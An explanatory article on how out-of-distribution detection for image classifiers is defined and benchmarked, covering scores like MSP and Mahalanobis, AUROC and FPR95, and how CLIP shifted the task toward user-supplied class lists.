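# How vision-language models changed the benchmarks and definitions of out-of-distribution detection

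## Out-of-distribution detection before vision-language models

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning system should recognise. In computer vision, the inputs are images, and an image that does belong to one of those classes is in-distribution (ID). The usual motive is safety. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving system that should issue a warning and hand control to a human when it encounters an object absent from its training data. It also gives the example of somebody uploading a selfie to a food classifier.

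In out-of-distribution detection, "distribution" originally meant the distribution of the training data. This worked well enough for the first few years, because a classifier had usually learned from one labelled dataset and anything foreign to that dataset counted as unknown. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, and the training data was no longer a usable reference point. Researchers have since changed the task's definition and its test sets, but they have kept the older scores and metrics and much of the vocabulary.

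### From an image to a decision

An image classifier works from a fixed list of $C$ classes. For an image $x$, its last layer produces one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A classifier's softmax probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows. Without a class for "none of these", a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a picture of a lorry still divides all the probability between cat and dog, and may strongly favour one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its top probability averaged 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between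 logits into large differences between probabilities.

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu et al., 2020) offers an explanation for why a classifier can be confident about an unknown image. A classifier trained only on known classes estimates the probability of class $k$ *given that the image is in-distribution (ID)*. This equals the probability that the image is ID and of class $k$, divided by the probability that it is ID. For an unknown image, both might be small, say 0.09 and 0.1, but their quotient is still 0.9.

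So the top probability is a poor measure of confidence taken by itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel's more useful finding was that it tends to be *lower* for unknown images than for known ones, and a detector needs nothing more than that difference. Their baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), takes the largest of the class probabilities as the image's score:

$$S(x)=\max_k\, p(y=k\mid x)$$

The detector accepts the image as ID if $S(x)\ge\gamma$ and rejects it otherwise. The user chooses the threshold $\gamma$, often so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and, five years after their paper, still described MSP as a hard-to-beat baseline. Many later detectors keep the threshold but replace $S$ with a more sophisticated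 score.

### Two numbers for judging a detector

Accuracy is a bad way to compare detectors. If 95% of test images are ID, a detector that accepts every image is 95% accurate but catches no OOD images. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which needs no threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a random ID image gets a higher score than a random OOD image, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The other common metric is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95). It is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower values are better.

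A made-up set of ten images shows how both work.

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.55 |
| Five OOD images | 0.92, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 |

AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD image pairs in which the ID image has the higher score. Here, five ID images and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The ID images at 0.98 and 0.95 score higher than all five OOD images. Those at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55 each score higher than every OOD image except the one at 0.92. The ID image therefore scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 88%.

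FPR95 uses a threshold that at least 95% of the ID images pass. Four out of five is only 80%, so all five must pass, and the threshold drops to 0.55. One OOD image, which scored 0.92, also passes, so FPR95 is 1/5, or 20%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images. If the lowest ID score drops from 0.55 to 0.35, AUROC falls from 88% to 76%, while FPR95 rises from 20% to 80%. Real test sets have thousands of images, so a single score affects the results less, but a detector can still look noticeably better on one metric than on the other.

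The meaning of "true positive" depends on which group is treated as positive, and papers differ on this. *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) and *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark and code library, treat ID images as positive, which gives the definition above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the library's next version, treats OOD images as positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR95 is not if the second convention is taken literally. The detector must then catch 95% of the OOD images, and the error is the share of ID images it wrongly rejects. In the original toy set, it would have to reject every image scoring 0.92 or less, including three of the five ID images, so FPR95 would be 60% instead of 20%.

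### Which differences count, and five names for the search

A test image can differ from the training images in two ways. In a semantic shift, the image shows a new class. In a covariate shift, the class is the same but looks different. Hsu and colleagues give the example of cartoons and sketches of objects that the classifier learned from photographs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues express both shifts in terms of $P(X,Y)$, the joint distribution of images $X$ and labels $Y$. Covariate shift changes only $P(X)$, while semantic shift changes both $P(Y)$ and $P(X)$, because new classes bring new kinds of images.

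Most research on OOD detection aims to detect semantic shift and leaves covariate shift to the classifier, which should still recognize a dog in a blurry photo. The survey allows exceptions, such as medical image classifiers, where a cautious hospital might prefer to reject any image unlike the training images, whatever its label. It also gives a broader definition that covers both cases, in which the detector should catch images to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

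Several research communities were working on versions of this problem under different names, often without reading one another. The survey's "generalized OOD detection" framework sorts five of them with four questions:

1. Is the shift to detect covariate or semantic?
2. Do the known images form one class or several?
3. Must the system also name the class of each known image?
4. Does the system train on one set and then meet new images, or does it get all the data at once?

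| Problem | Shift to detect | Known classes | Names the known class? | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Covariate ("sensory") or semantic | Treated as one whole | No | Train, then test |
| Novelty detection | Semantic | One or several | No | Train, then test |
| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Several | Yes | Train, then test |
| OOD detection | Semantic | Several | Yes | Train, then test |
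| Outlier detection | Either | Whatever the majority is | No | All at once |

Sensory anomaly detection is used in factories, where the product is always the same and the system looks for defects such as scratches. Semantic anomaly detection looks for a difference in category, as when a detector separates hotdogs from everything else. Novelty detection is hard to tell from semantic anomaly detection, and the survey notes that many people use the two terms interchangeably. The difference is mostly that an anomaly is treated as a suspected fault and a novelty as something to learn from. Outlier detection fits the framework least well because it has no training phase. A typical use is to clean a dataset by removing images that do not resemble the rest.

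The rows for open-set recognition and OOD detection are identical. According to the survey, the two differ mainly in how researchers build the tests. Open-set researchers split a single dataset by class, for instance training on six of the ten handwritten digits and treating the other four as unknown. OOD researchers keep the whole dataset as ID and use other datasets as the unknowns. Open-set researchers also tend not to use extra training data, and OOD detection covers a wider range of tasks. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) found no open-set papers based on vision-language models in the leading venues, and concluded that OOD detection had absorbed open-set recognition.

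### Train on one dataset, test on others

The practice of testing OOD detection on other datasets led to a standard protocol. For example, researchers train a network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, a set of tiny colour photographs in 100 classes covering subjects such as fish, flowers, household devices and vehicles. The network then scores the CIFAR-100 test images and images from a dataset that shares no classes with CIFAR-100. Researchers compute an AUROC from the two sets of scores.

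The difficulty of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection depends on which dataset supplies the OOD images. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) compares two choices when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-100 classes such as fish and flowers. This is called far-OOD, and by 2021 several detectors reached an AUROC close to 99% on it. CIFAR-10 shares no classes with CIFAR-100, but many of its classes resemble CIFAR-100 classes, as trucks resemble pickup trucks. This is called near-OOD, and the best published AUROC was about 85%.

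Researchers have drawn the boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD in at least three ways. In the first OpenOOD, near-OOD datasets differ from the known classes only in content, while far-OOD datasets also differ obviously in style. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses image content to draw the boundary for CIFAR. For ImageNet-1k, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues judged that content was not enough to separate near from far, so they grouped the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses the confusion log probability, a measure introduced in earlier work by Winkens and colleagues. An ensemble of classifiers estimates how likely an OOD image is to pass for a given known class. These estimates are averaged over the test set, and the logarithm of the result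 is a negative number that is lower for datasets further from the known classes. By the 2022 paper's cut-off, pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) are far-OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits, although the first OpenOOD lists the same pair as near-OOD.

Nor is far always easier. Zhang and colleagues' results for plain MSP, as AUROC averaged over the datasets in each group, are these:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
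|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 90.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 77.76% |
| ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset) | 83.34% | 90.13% |
| ImageNet-1k | 76.02% | 85.23% |

The order is reversed on CIFAR-100. Its far group includes Places365, a dataset of scene images that Fort and colleagues class among the harder test sets for CIFAR models.

The move from CIFAR to ImageNet-1k also mattered because MSP gets much worse as the number of classes grows. Huang and Li trained the same type of network on subsets of ImageNet with more and more classes, and the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with all 1,000. Results on ten-class problems were therefore a weak guide to performance on larger ones. Their benchmark, which became popular, uses ImageNet-1k as ID and, as OOD, 10,000 images each from iNaturalist (110 plant categories), SUN and Places (50 scene categories each), plus 5,640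 close-ups of textures. They chose the plant and scene categories by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet.

A standard benchmark could settle which images may be used for tuning and training. Researchers often tuned early detectors on the same OOD datasets they used for the final test. Hsu and colleagues showed in 2020 that detectors could be tuned on ID images alone. Zhang and colleagues instead set aside separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that never occur in the test. They applied the same rule to methods that train on example outliers, because the first OpenOOD had let some training outliers share classes with the test outliers, which turns detection into ordinary classification.

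Conventionally trained classifiers are still evaluated this way. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) compares four training objectives on OpenOOD's near and far groups. *RankOOD* (2025) reports near-OOD AUROCs for MSP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 that match Zhang and colleagues' to the second decimal, so results published two years apart can be compared directly. It also reports a high FPR95 on CIFAR-10, 48.17%, despite an AUROC of 88%.

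### The jump of 2021

Fort and colleagues soon raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 85% to 96%. They fine-tuned a Vision Transformer, a type of network then new to image recognition, on CIFAR-100. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with some 21,000 categories. The share of image pairs that the detector ordered wrongly fell from 15% to 4%.

Part of the gain came from the score. With MSP the best network reached 92.08%, already well above the old record. The 96.23% came from the Mahalanobis score, which ignores the class probabilities and looks at the embedding $z$, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. For each class $c$ one takes the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of the training images, together with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and measures the distance to the nearest class:

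$$S(x)=-\min_c \tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

An image far from every class in this space gets a low score.

The other causes of the difference are harder to identify. A large convolutional network (the older design) with the same pretraining classified CIFAR-100 about as well as the best transformer, with 91.55% accuracy against 91.71%, but its AUROC was only 90.10%, so better classification does not explain the difference. The transformer design does not explain it either, since MLP-Mixer, which has no attention mechanism, reached an AUROC of 95.31%. Labels helped. A transformer pretrained without them reached 88.78%, against 93.05% for one pretrained with labels that the researchers stopped early to match the first one's accuracy. But every network in these comparisons had large-scale pretraining, so they do not show how much the pretraining itself contributed.

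Fort and colleagues also took the test themselves, sorting 3,780 images by eye, and scored about 96%. They did so in the easier direction, with the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the known ones, where their best network scored 98.52%. In the harder direction, with CIFAR-10 as the unknown set, some of the network's remaining errors came from mislabelled images. The CIFAR-10 images that it most confidently took for known classes included a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer".

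A score of 96% on CIFAR is no longer the frontier, but the result is a turning point because it changed the protocol. The known classes were still those of CIFAR-100 and the researchers still trained on its images, but the network had previously learned from millions of other pictures in thousands of other categories. "Different from the training data" could now mean different from the CIFAR-100 images or different from the images used in the earlier training.

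### Classifying from names alone

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which removed the need for a training set for the known classes. CLIP consists of two networks trained together, one that turns images into embeddings and one that does the same for text. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 captioned images, increasing the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its own caption and decreasing it for all the mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way.

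To classify an image, the user writes down the class names and puts each into a phrase such as "A photo of a dog." CLIP computes the image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v_k$ for each class, takes the cosine similarities, divides them by a constant $\tau$ called the temperature and applies softmax:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(u,v_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp\big(\cos(u,v_j)/\tau\big)}$$

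CLIP also learned its temperature $\tau$ during training, with $1/\tau$ capped at 100. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) writes the logit as 100 times the cosine similarity. This factor greatly changes the softmax probabilities. If an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22 to three class names, softmax on the raw values gives the first class about 35%, while softmax on the values multiplied by 100 gives it 99.3%.

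Given the class names but no ImageNet training images, CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet correctly. This matched ResNet-50, a well-known network trained on all 1.28 million of those images. Putting "A photo of a" before each class name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare names, and averaging over 80 phrasings added another 3.5. Bare names can also be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird.

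With CLIP, a user can change the known classes by typing a new list of names. The softmax still divides all the probability among the listed names, so CLIP needs a detector as much as earlier classifiers did, and at first it was not a good one itself. In Fort and colleagues' tests, it reached an AUROC of 69.49% against CIFAR-10 when given only the CIFAR-100 class names, and a far higher one when also given the names of the unknown classes. CLIP's training set of 400 million captioned images from the internet almost certainly includes cats and trucks, so the old definition of the task, based on training data, could not determine what CLIP should reject. As Miyai and colleagues describe, researchers came to define the unknown by the user's list of names.

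## Deciding what counts as out-of-distribution

A conventional classifier's training set defined the classes the user wanted it to recognise and was also a fair record of what it had learned. CLIP's captioned training images cover far more than any one user's task, so an image can resemble them and still be irrelevant to the user. A class the user does care about may also be rare in the captions. Researchers therefore have to define out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to either the user's classes or what the model has learned.

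### Four definitions and one dog

Researchers have proposed at least four definitions:

1. The training-data definition: an image is OOD if it comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. The generalisation definition: an image is OOD if the model cannot, or should not, generalise to it.
3. The label-set definition: an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes on the user's list.
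4. The stage-aware definition: an image is OOD if it is unlikely under the data from some stage of training that matters for the task.

The training-data definition predates CLIP. The generalisation definition comes from the survey Yang and colleagues published later in the same year as CLIP. Most work with CLIP uses the label-set definition. The stage-aware definition dates from 2026.

Suppose a user's list of classes contains vehicles, furniture and a single dog class, "dalmatian", and the image to be classified shows a Great Pyrenees, a large white mountain dog. A conventional classifier trained on labelled photographs of the listed classes never saw the breed and cannot name it. The breed is also not on the list, and the image is unlike anything in the classifier's single training stage. All four definitions therefore make the image OOD, and the choice between them hardly matters for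 such a classifier.

For CLIP they disagree, and some of the answers change again if the user first fine-tunes CLIP on photographs of the listed classes.

| Definition | CLIP with the list only | CLIP fine-tuned on the listed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | ID, since the captioned images almost certainly include the breed | Unclear: ID against the captioned images, OOD against the fine-tuning images |
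| Generalisation | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |
| Label set | OOD | OOD |
| Stage-aware | ID, since pretraining is the only stage | OOD, since fine-tuning matters for the task |

The generalisation definition gives no fixed answer because it depends on both what the model can recognise and what it should recognise. CLIP can probably recognise a Great Pyrenees if given the name, since the breed is an ImageNet class. Whether it should recognise one depends on what the user meant by "dalmatian". A dalmatian breeder wants the image rejected, but someone who used the word to mean dogs in general does not.

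### Why the list of names replaced the training data

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) gave an early statement of the label-set definition. A set of class names $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{in}}$ defines the task, and OOD is relative to those classes, "not the data distribution during pre-training". The detector is a function of the image, the names and CLIP's two encoders, and returns "in" or "out". The paper's detector, maximum concept matching (MCM), is the earlier maximum softmax probability score with a classifier's logits replaced by CLIP's similarities between the image and the listed names, and the temperature $\tau$ set to 1. An image that passes the threshold receives the best-matching name, so the same similarities are used for both detection and classification.

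In their survey, Miyai and colleagues write the same idea in terms of distributions. $P(\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}})$ is the distribution of meanings that the user's class labels represent, and the detector should catch test images from a distribution with a semantic shift:

$$P(\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}})\neq P(\mathcal{Y}_{\text{OOD}})$$

They add that an ideal detector rejects images whose meaning lies outside the support of $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$ (outside everything the list covers) and keeps its accuracy on the rest. This condition matters more than the inequality, which is too weak on its own. For example, a collection with equal numbers of cats and dogs and another that is 90% cats have different label distributions, yet neither contains anything unknown to a user who listed both animals.

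The argument against the training-data and generalisation definitions is that CLIP's knowledge is so broad that whether an image is OOD for the user doesn't depend on CLIP's pretraining data or its ability to generalise. This seems right about the training-data definition, which is also hard to apply because OpenAI never released the images, so outsiders cannot check what was in them. The argument is only half successful against the generalisation definition, which counts an image as OOD if the model cannot or should not generalise to it. It rules out "cannot" as a criterion, because CLIP can generalise to many images the user has no interest in. It does not rule out "should not", and a list of class names is one way to specify what the model should not generalise to. The label-set definition is therefore better described as a narrower version of the generalisation definition than as a break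 with it.

Under the narrower definition, anyone can decide whether an image is OOD from its true label and the list, without knowing anything about the model. Two laboratories with different models will agree on the right answers, and they can set a new task by editing the list. Under the "cannot" half of the generalisation definition, each model would need its own test set, and someone would have to find out what the model could do before putting that set together.

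### Scope and failure

The drawback of this definition is that it describes the scope of a task, while people usually want a detector to avoid mistakes. A label-set detector addresses one kind of mistake, in which a model limited to a closed list gives an unlisted object a wrong name. It is not designed to catch a listed object that the model misclassifies, perhaps because the photograph is blurred or the class was rare in the pretraining captions.

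Vision-language models often mistake one listed class for another. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) gave a version of CLIP all 1,000 ImageNet class names and the 50,000 validation images. It classified 31,023 images correctly. The other 18,977 were misclassified but in-distribution (ID), so a perfect OOD detector would flag none of them. Miller and colleagues also found that softmax confidence was worse at detecting unlisted objects than at detecting confusions between listed ones, so users can't assume that one confidence score handles both problems equally well.

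The stage-aware definition is an attempt to bring the model back in. It comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, a position paper about how large pretrained models of several kinds should cope with unfamiliar inputs. Such a model goes through several stages of training, for example pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and a later stage that uses human preferences. Each stage $k$ has its own data distribution $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$. An input $x$ is OOD for stage $k$ if it is unlikely under that distribution, for instance if

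$$p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x)<\gamma_k$$

for some threshold $\gamma_k$. It is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD for at least one stage that is relevant to the task.

Defining out-of-distribution separately for each training stage helps diagnose failures. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may resemble plenty of the pretraining data but none of the fine-tuning data. If the model fails on it, the model has the knowledge but didn't follow the instruction, which requires a different remedy than missing knowledge would. The label-set definition can't distinguish these two kinds of failure.

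The stage-aware definition is hard to apply to CLIP. Wang and colleagues classify training distributions by how much of the data outsiders can see, and call a distribution "unobservable" when no sample is available. CLIP's original pretraining set is close to unobservable. The definition also does not specify which stages are relevant.

There is a further problem with using low probability as the criterion. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the probability of an input under the known data is a different quantity from the probability that the input came from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule the latter is proportional to

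$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

and knowing the denominator does not settle the ratio. Their example has one dimension. The known data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the unknown data one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Score each point by its likelihood under a normal distribution with mean $\mu$. With $\mu=0$ the model of the known data is exactly right, and the AUROC works out at about 86%. If $\mu$ moves off towards minus infinity, the model becomes absurd as a description of the known data, but the AUROC climbs towards 92%, because the score now simply ranks points from left to right and the unknown ones lie to the right. A perfect estimate of $p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x)$ would therefore still not guarantee the best detector.

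Benchmarks still use the label-set definition, mostly because people can apply it. A good score under that definition is not evidence that a model can predict its own errors.

### A list of names is still a closed set

Miller and colleagues argue that CLIP does not eliminate the problem of unknown classes, however broad its training data. CLIP compares an image with a finite set of text queries and returns the nearest one, so its users assume that every test class is among the queries. This assumption can fail in the same way as the assumption behind older classifiers, that every test class was in the training set.

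To isolate the effect, they show each ImageNet image to a model twice, first with a list of all 1,000 class names and then with the name of the pictured class deleted, which leaves 999 names and no correct answer. The image and the model are the same in both runs, so the image goes from in-distribution to out-of-distribution only because the list changed.

A good confidence score should be high for the correct answers in the first run and low for the answers in the second. Miller and colleagues tested six models that match images with text, including CLIP. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the correct answers, between 46% and 58% of the accepted answers were correct, depending on the model. CLIP's softmax score gave 46.2%, not much better than the 38% that accepting every answer would have given. CLIP's FPR95 was about 69%, meaning that it accepted about 69% of the images whose true name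 was missing. Raising the threshold until 95% of accepted answers were correct would discard all but 3.4% of CLIP's correct answers.

CLIP's AUROC in this test was 79.7%. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 90.77% for MCM on the popular ImageNet benchmark, where the unknown images show plants, scenes and textures. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the CLIP versions and temperatures differ. Still, the lower score is unsurprising, because ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and removing "dalmatian" from the list leaves many similar classes.

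When Miller and colleagues added more dictionary nouns to the list, both accuracy and the ability to reject unknowns got worse as the list grew. The added classes came from WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary of English, and were related to the ImageNet classes without being their closest relatives. They also tried adding thousands of meaningless strings such as "braxl", hoping that unknown images would match those. For the model ImageBind, adding 2,500 random strings cut wrong answers in the second run from 50,000 to 22,872, but lowered accuracy in the first run from 76.8% to 68.4%.

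The deletion test needs accurate labels, a weakness that Miller and colleagues acknowledge in part. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from more than one of its classes, but the test accepts only one label for each picture. If a picture shows a dalmatian chasing a tennis ball and the researcher deletes "dalmatian", "tennis ball" is a correct answer, but the test counts it as an error. Some of the failures above must be of this kind, though it would take a great many to change the overall result.

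### How open-set recognition merged into OOD detection

Miller and colleagues call their subject open-set recognition, but they use the label-set definition of an unknown image, as Miyai and colleagues observe. This shared definition is a large part of the case for treating open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as one field.

Open-set recognition and OOD detection had differed mainly in how their tests were built. In the CLIP period, OOD researchers adopted the open-set practice of splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes. Ming and colleagues built ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, two small sets of similar but separate ImageNet classes, and other groups followed with larger splits. In their survey, Miyai and colleagues call this arrangement "hard" OOD detection and reserve "near" for similar classes that come from a different dataset. They conclude that no boundary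 remains between the two tasks, because both now use the same definition and the same kind of test.

They back this up with a hand count of papers that use vision-language models, taken from leading conferences and journals. The first version of the survey, which found no open-set papers, appeared in July 2024 with a count that stopped in June. Miyai and colleagues revised it in June 2025, and the survey came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* the same year. The revised count runs to April 2025. Adding up the papers it lists gives:

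| Problem | Papers, 2021 to April 2025 |
|---|---|
| OOD detection | 26 |
| Sensory anomaly detection, mostly industrial inspection | 21 |
| Semantic anomaly or novelty detection | 3 |
| Open-set recognition | 1 |
| Outlier detection | 1 |

Two papers appear under both kinds of anomaly detection. Including the extra months added the only open-set paper, by Miller and colleagues, but did not change the conclusion.

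The count is weaker evidence than it looks. If researchers who would once have written "open-set recognition" in their titles now write "OOD detection", the table will show one field shrinking and the other growing even if nobody has changed what they work on. That is compatible with a merger, but the identical definitions are better evidence of one than the totals are. The label "inactive" also covers different situations. Semantic anomaly detection with one known class became inactive partly because detectors had reached around 99% on its usual datasets, and Miyai and colleagues think harder datasets could revive it.

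Industrial anomaly detection kept its old definition because that definition never depended on what a model had learned. The manufacturer decides what a normal screw looks like, so a scratched screw is defective even if CLIP's training data included many scratched screws. For models that answer in words, the survey describes a different successor to OOD detection, which is recognizing questions that have no valid answer.

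### Sub-types, ambiguous names and crowded pictures

A list of class names is enough to decide which images are out-of-distribution only when it is clear which images belong to which names, and in three common situations that is unclear.

Whether a sub-type counts as ID depends on how specific the listed class names are. If the list contains "dog", a picture of a Great Pyrenees is ID, but if it contains only "dalmatian", the same picture is OOD. The working rule appears to be that everything below a listed name in the class hierarchy counts as known and everything beside it does not. This rule assumes an agreed hierarchy. Ming and colleagues use dog as a known class and wolf as an unknown one, which matches everyday English. But many biologists classify the domestic dog as a subspecies of the grey wolf, and on that view a dog would be ID for a user who listed "wolf". The rule also assumes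 that the picture shows enough to identify the class. A white dog on a distant hillside has a breed, and so a correct status under a list of breeds, but it may be impossible to tell the breed from the photograph.

Ambiguous class names raise a different difficulty. Suppose a building firm lists "crane" as a class and its camera sends a picture of a bird of that name. Miyai and colleagues define OOD images as those that belong to no class *text* provided by the user. The bird matches the text, so a detector that accepts it is correct under this definition, even though the firm meant the machine. CLIP receives only the text, so it has no other record of what the firm meant. Longer descriptions, such as "a construction crane", reduce the problem, and whoever builds the test has to specify which sense counts.

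Crowded pictures are the hardest of the three cases, because even a complete and unambiguous list of classes may not determine which pictures the user wants to count as ID. In *GL-MCM*, Miyai and colleagues note that most pictures in the ImageNet class "stretcher" also show people. If only pictures free of unlisted objects counted as ID, a detector would have to reject most of the stretcher pictures. They argue that whether a mixed picture is ID depends on the task and the user's needs, and they built a detector that can be adjusted accordingly.

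The difficulty for MCM is that it uses one embedding for the whole image, and that embedding blends the stretcher with the people around it. Inside CLIP's image encoder there is also a grid of embeddings for separate regions, 14 by 14 in the version they used. Their local score compares every region with every listed name, applies softmax over the names, and keeps the highest probability found anywhere in the picture. The final score adds the two:

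$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}}=S_{\text{MCM}}+\lambda\, S_{\text{L-MCM}}$$

An image needs a dominant known object to score well when $\lambda$ is small, but a known object in a corner can be enough when $\lambda$ is larger. Miyai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for ImageNet and to 1 for two sets of pictures that they assembled from the photograph collections MS-COCO and Pascal VOC. Each picture in those two sets contains objects of one known class and at least one unknown class, and counts as ID.

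| Known images | MCM: FPR95 / AUROC | GL-MCM: FPR95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42.74% / 90.77% | 35.25% / 91.51% |
| MS-COCO, mixed pictures | 73.96% / 85.55% | 62.21% / 87.94% |
| Pascal VOC, mixed pictures | 38.88% / 92.86% | 31.12% / 93.81% |

MCM performs much worse on the MS-COCO images than on ImageNet. This is expected if objects outside the class list dilute the image embedding, but the two tests also use different classes and OOD images. Adding the local score improves results on ImageNet too, which suggests that some of its photographs contain objects besides the labeled one. The global score is still needed, because AUROC on ImageNet drops to 73.73% with the local score alone.

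These results depend on counting mixed pictures as ID. This follows from the label-set definition, since a mixed picture does belong to one of the listed classes. It suits photo search but works poorly for a car. If the car's camera captures a listed van and an unlisted animal in the road, the van makes the picture ID, even though the animal is the reason for having a detector. NINCO, a set of OOD images for ImageNet, avoids the question by excluding any picture in which a known object is visible.

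A more direct solution would be to judge each object separately. Miyai and colleagues describe this as unexplored for vision-language models, which is slightly odd because they include open-set recognition in OOD detection, and Miller and colleagues had already tested seven object detectors for this failure. Most of the detectors had a built-in "background" option for unlisted objects. Even so, when the names of the objects present were removed from the list, the detectors produced between roughly 100,000 and 1.5 million false detections on 4,952 photographs. Many of these had low confidence, but none of the confidence scores separated them well from the correct detections.

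### The charge that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that even if everybody agreed on which images are OOD, conventional detectors would be unsuited to finding them. These detectors examine the confidence or internal features of a classifier trained only on the known classes. The classifier is trained to separate those classes from one another, so it need not learn features that don't help with that. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Low confidence shows that the classifier does not strongly favour any label, and features far from those of the training images show that its internal representation is unusual, but neither is the same as the image coming from a different distribution.

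Their simplest demonstration used a small network that classified CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on images of dogs. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning any features that distinguish cats from dogs, and this network's features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance.

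For ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error no detector could remove. They trained a simple linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the network's features for both known and unknown images, giving it information no real detector gets. They tested it on ImageNet-OOD, a set of unknown classes close to those of ImageNet. Even with the largest network they tried, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong, since the oracle draws only a flat boundary through the features and a more flexible one might do better. It is still a reasonable estimate, and real detectors scored well below the oracle.

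Much of the remaining gap came from features that were irrelevant to telling in-distribution and OOD images apart. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis score improved by over 10 percentage points on average. But they had to look at the OOD images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist.

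Confidence scores also performed poorly on ImageNet pictures that show several known classes. A classifier should be unsure which label to give such a picture, even though the picture is clearly ID. When Li and colleagues tested only these pictures against ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 60%.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (July 2026) presents its findings as complementary to theirs and reports a similar gap between oracle and detector on other test sets. It also traces one bad result to an error in a benchmark, which had placed a class from the training data among the OOD images. The AUROC there was 32.6%, worse than guessing, and it rose to 91.1% under a corrected protocol. A very low score may therefore come from a fault in the test, and one has to rule that out before blaming the detector. This does not explain the example with cats and dogs, where the test was sound.

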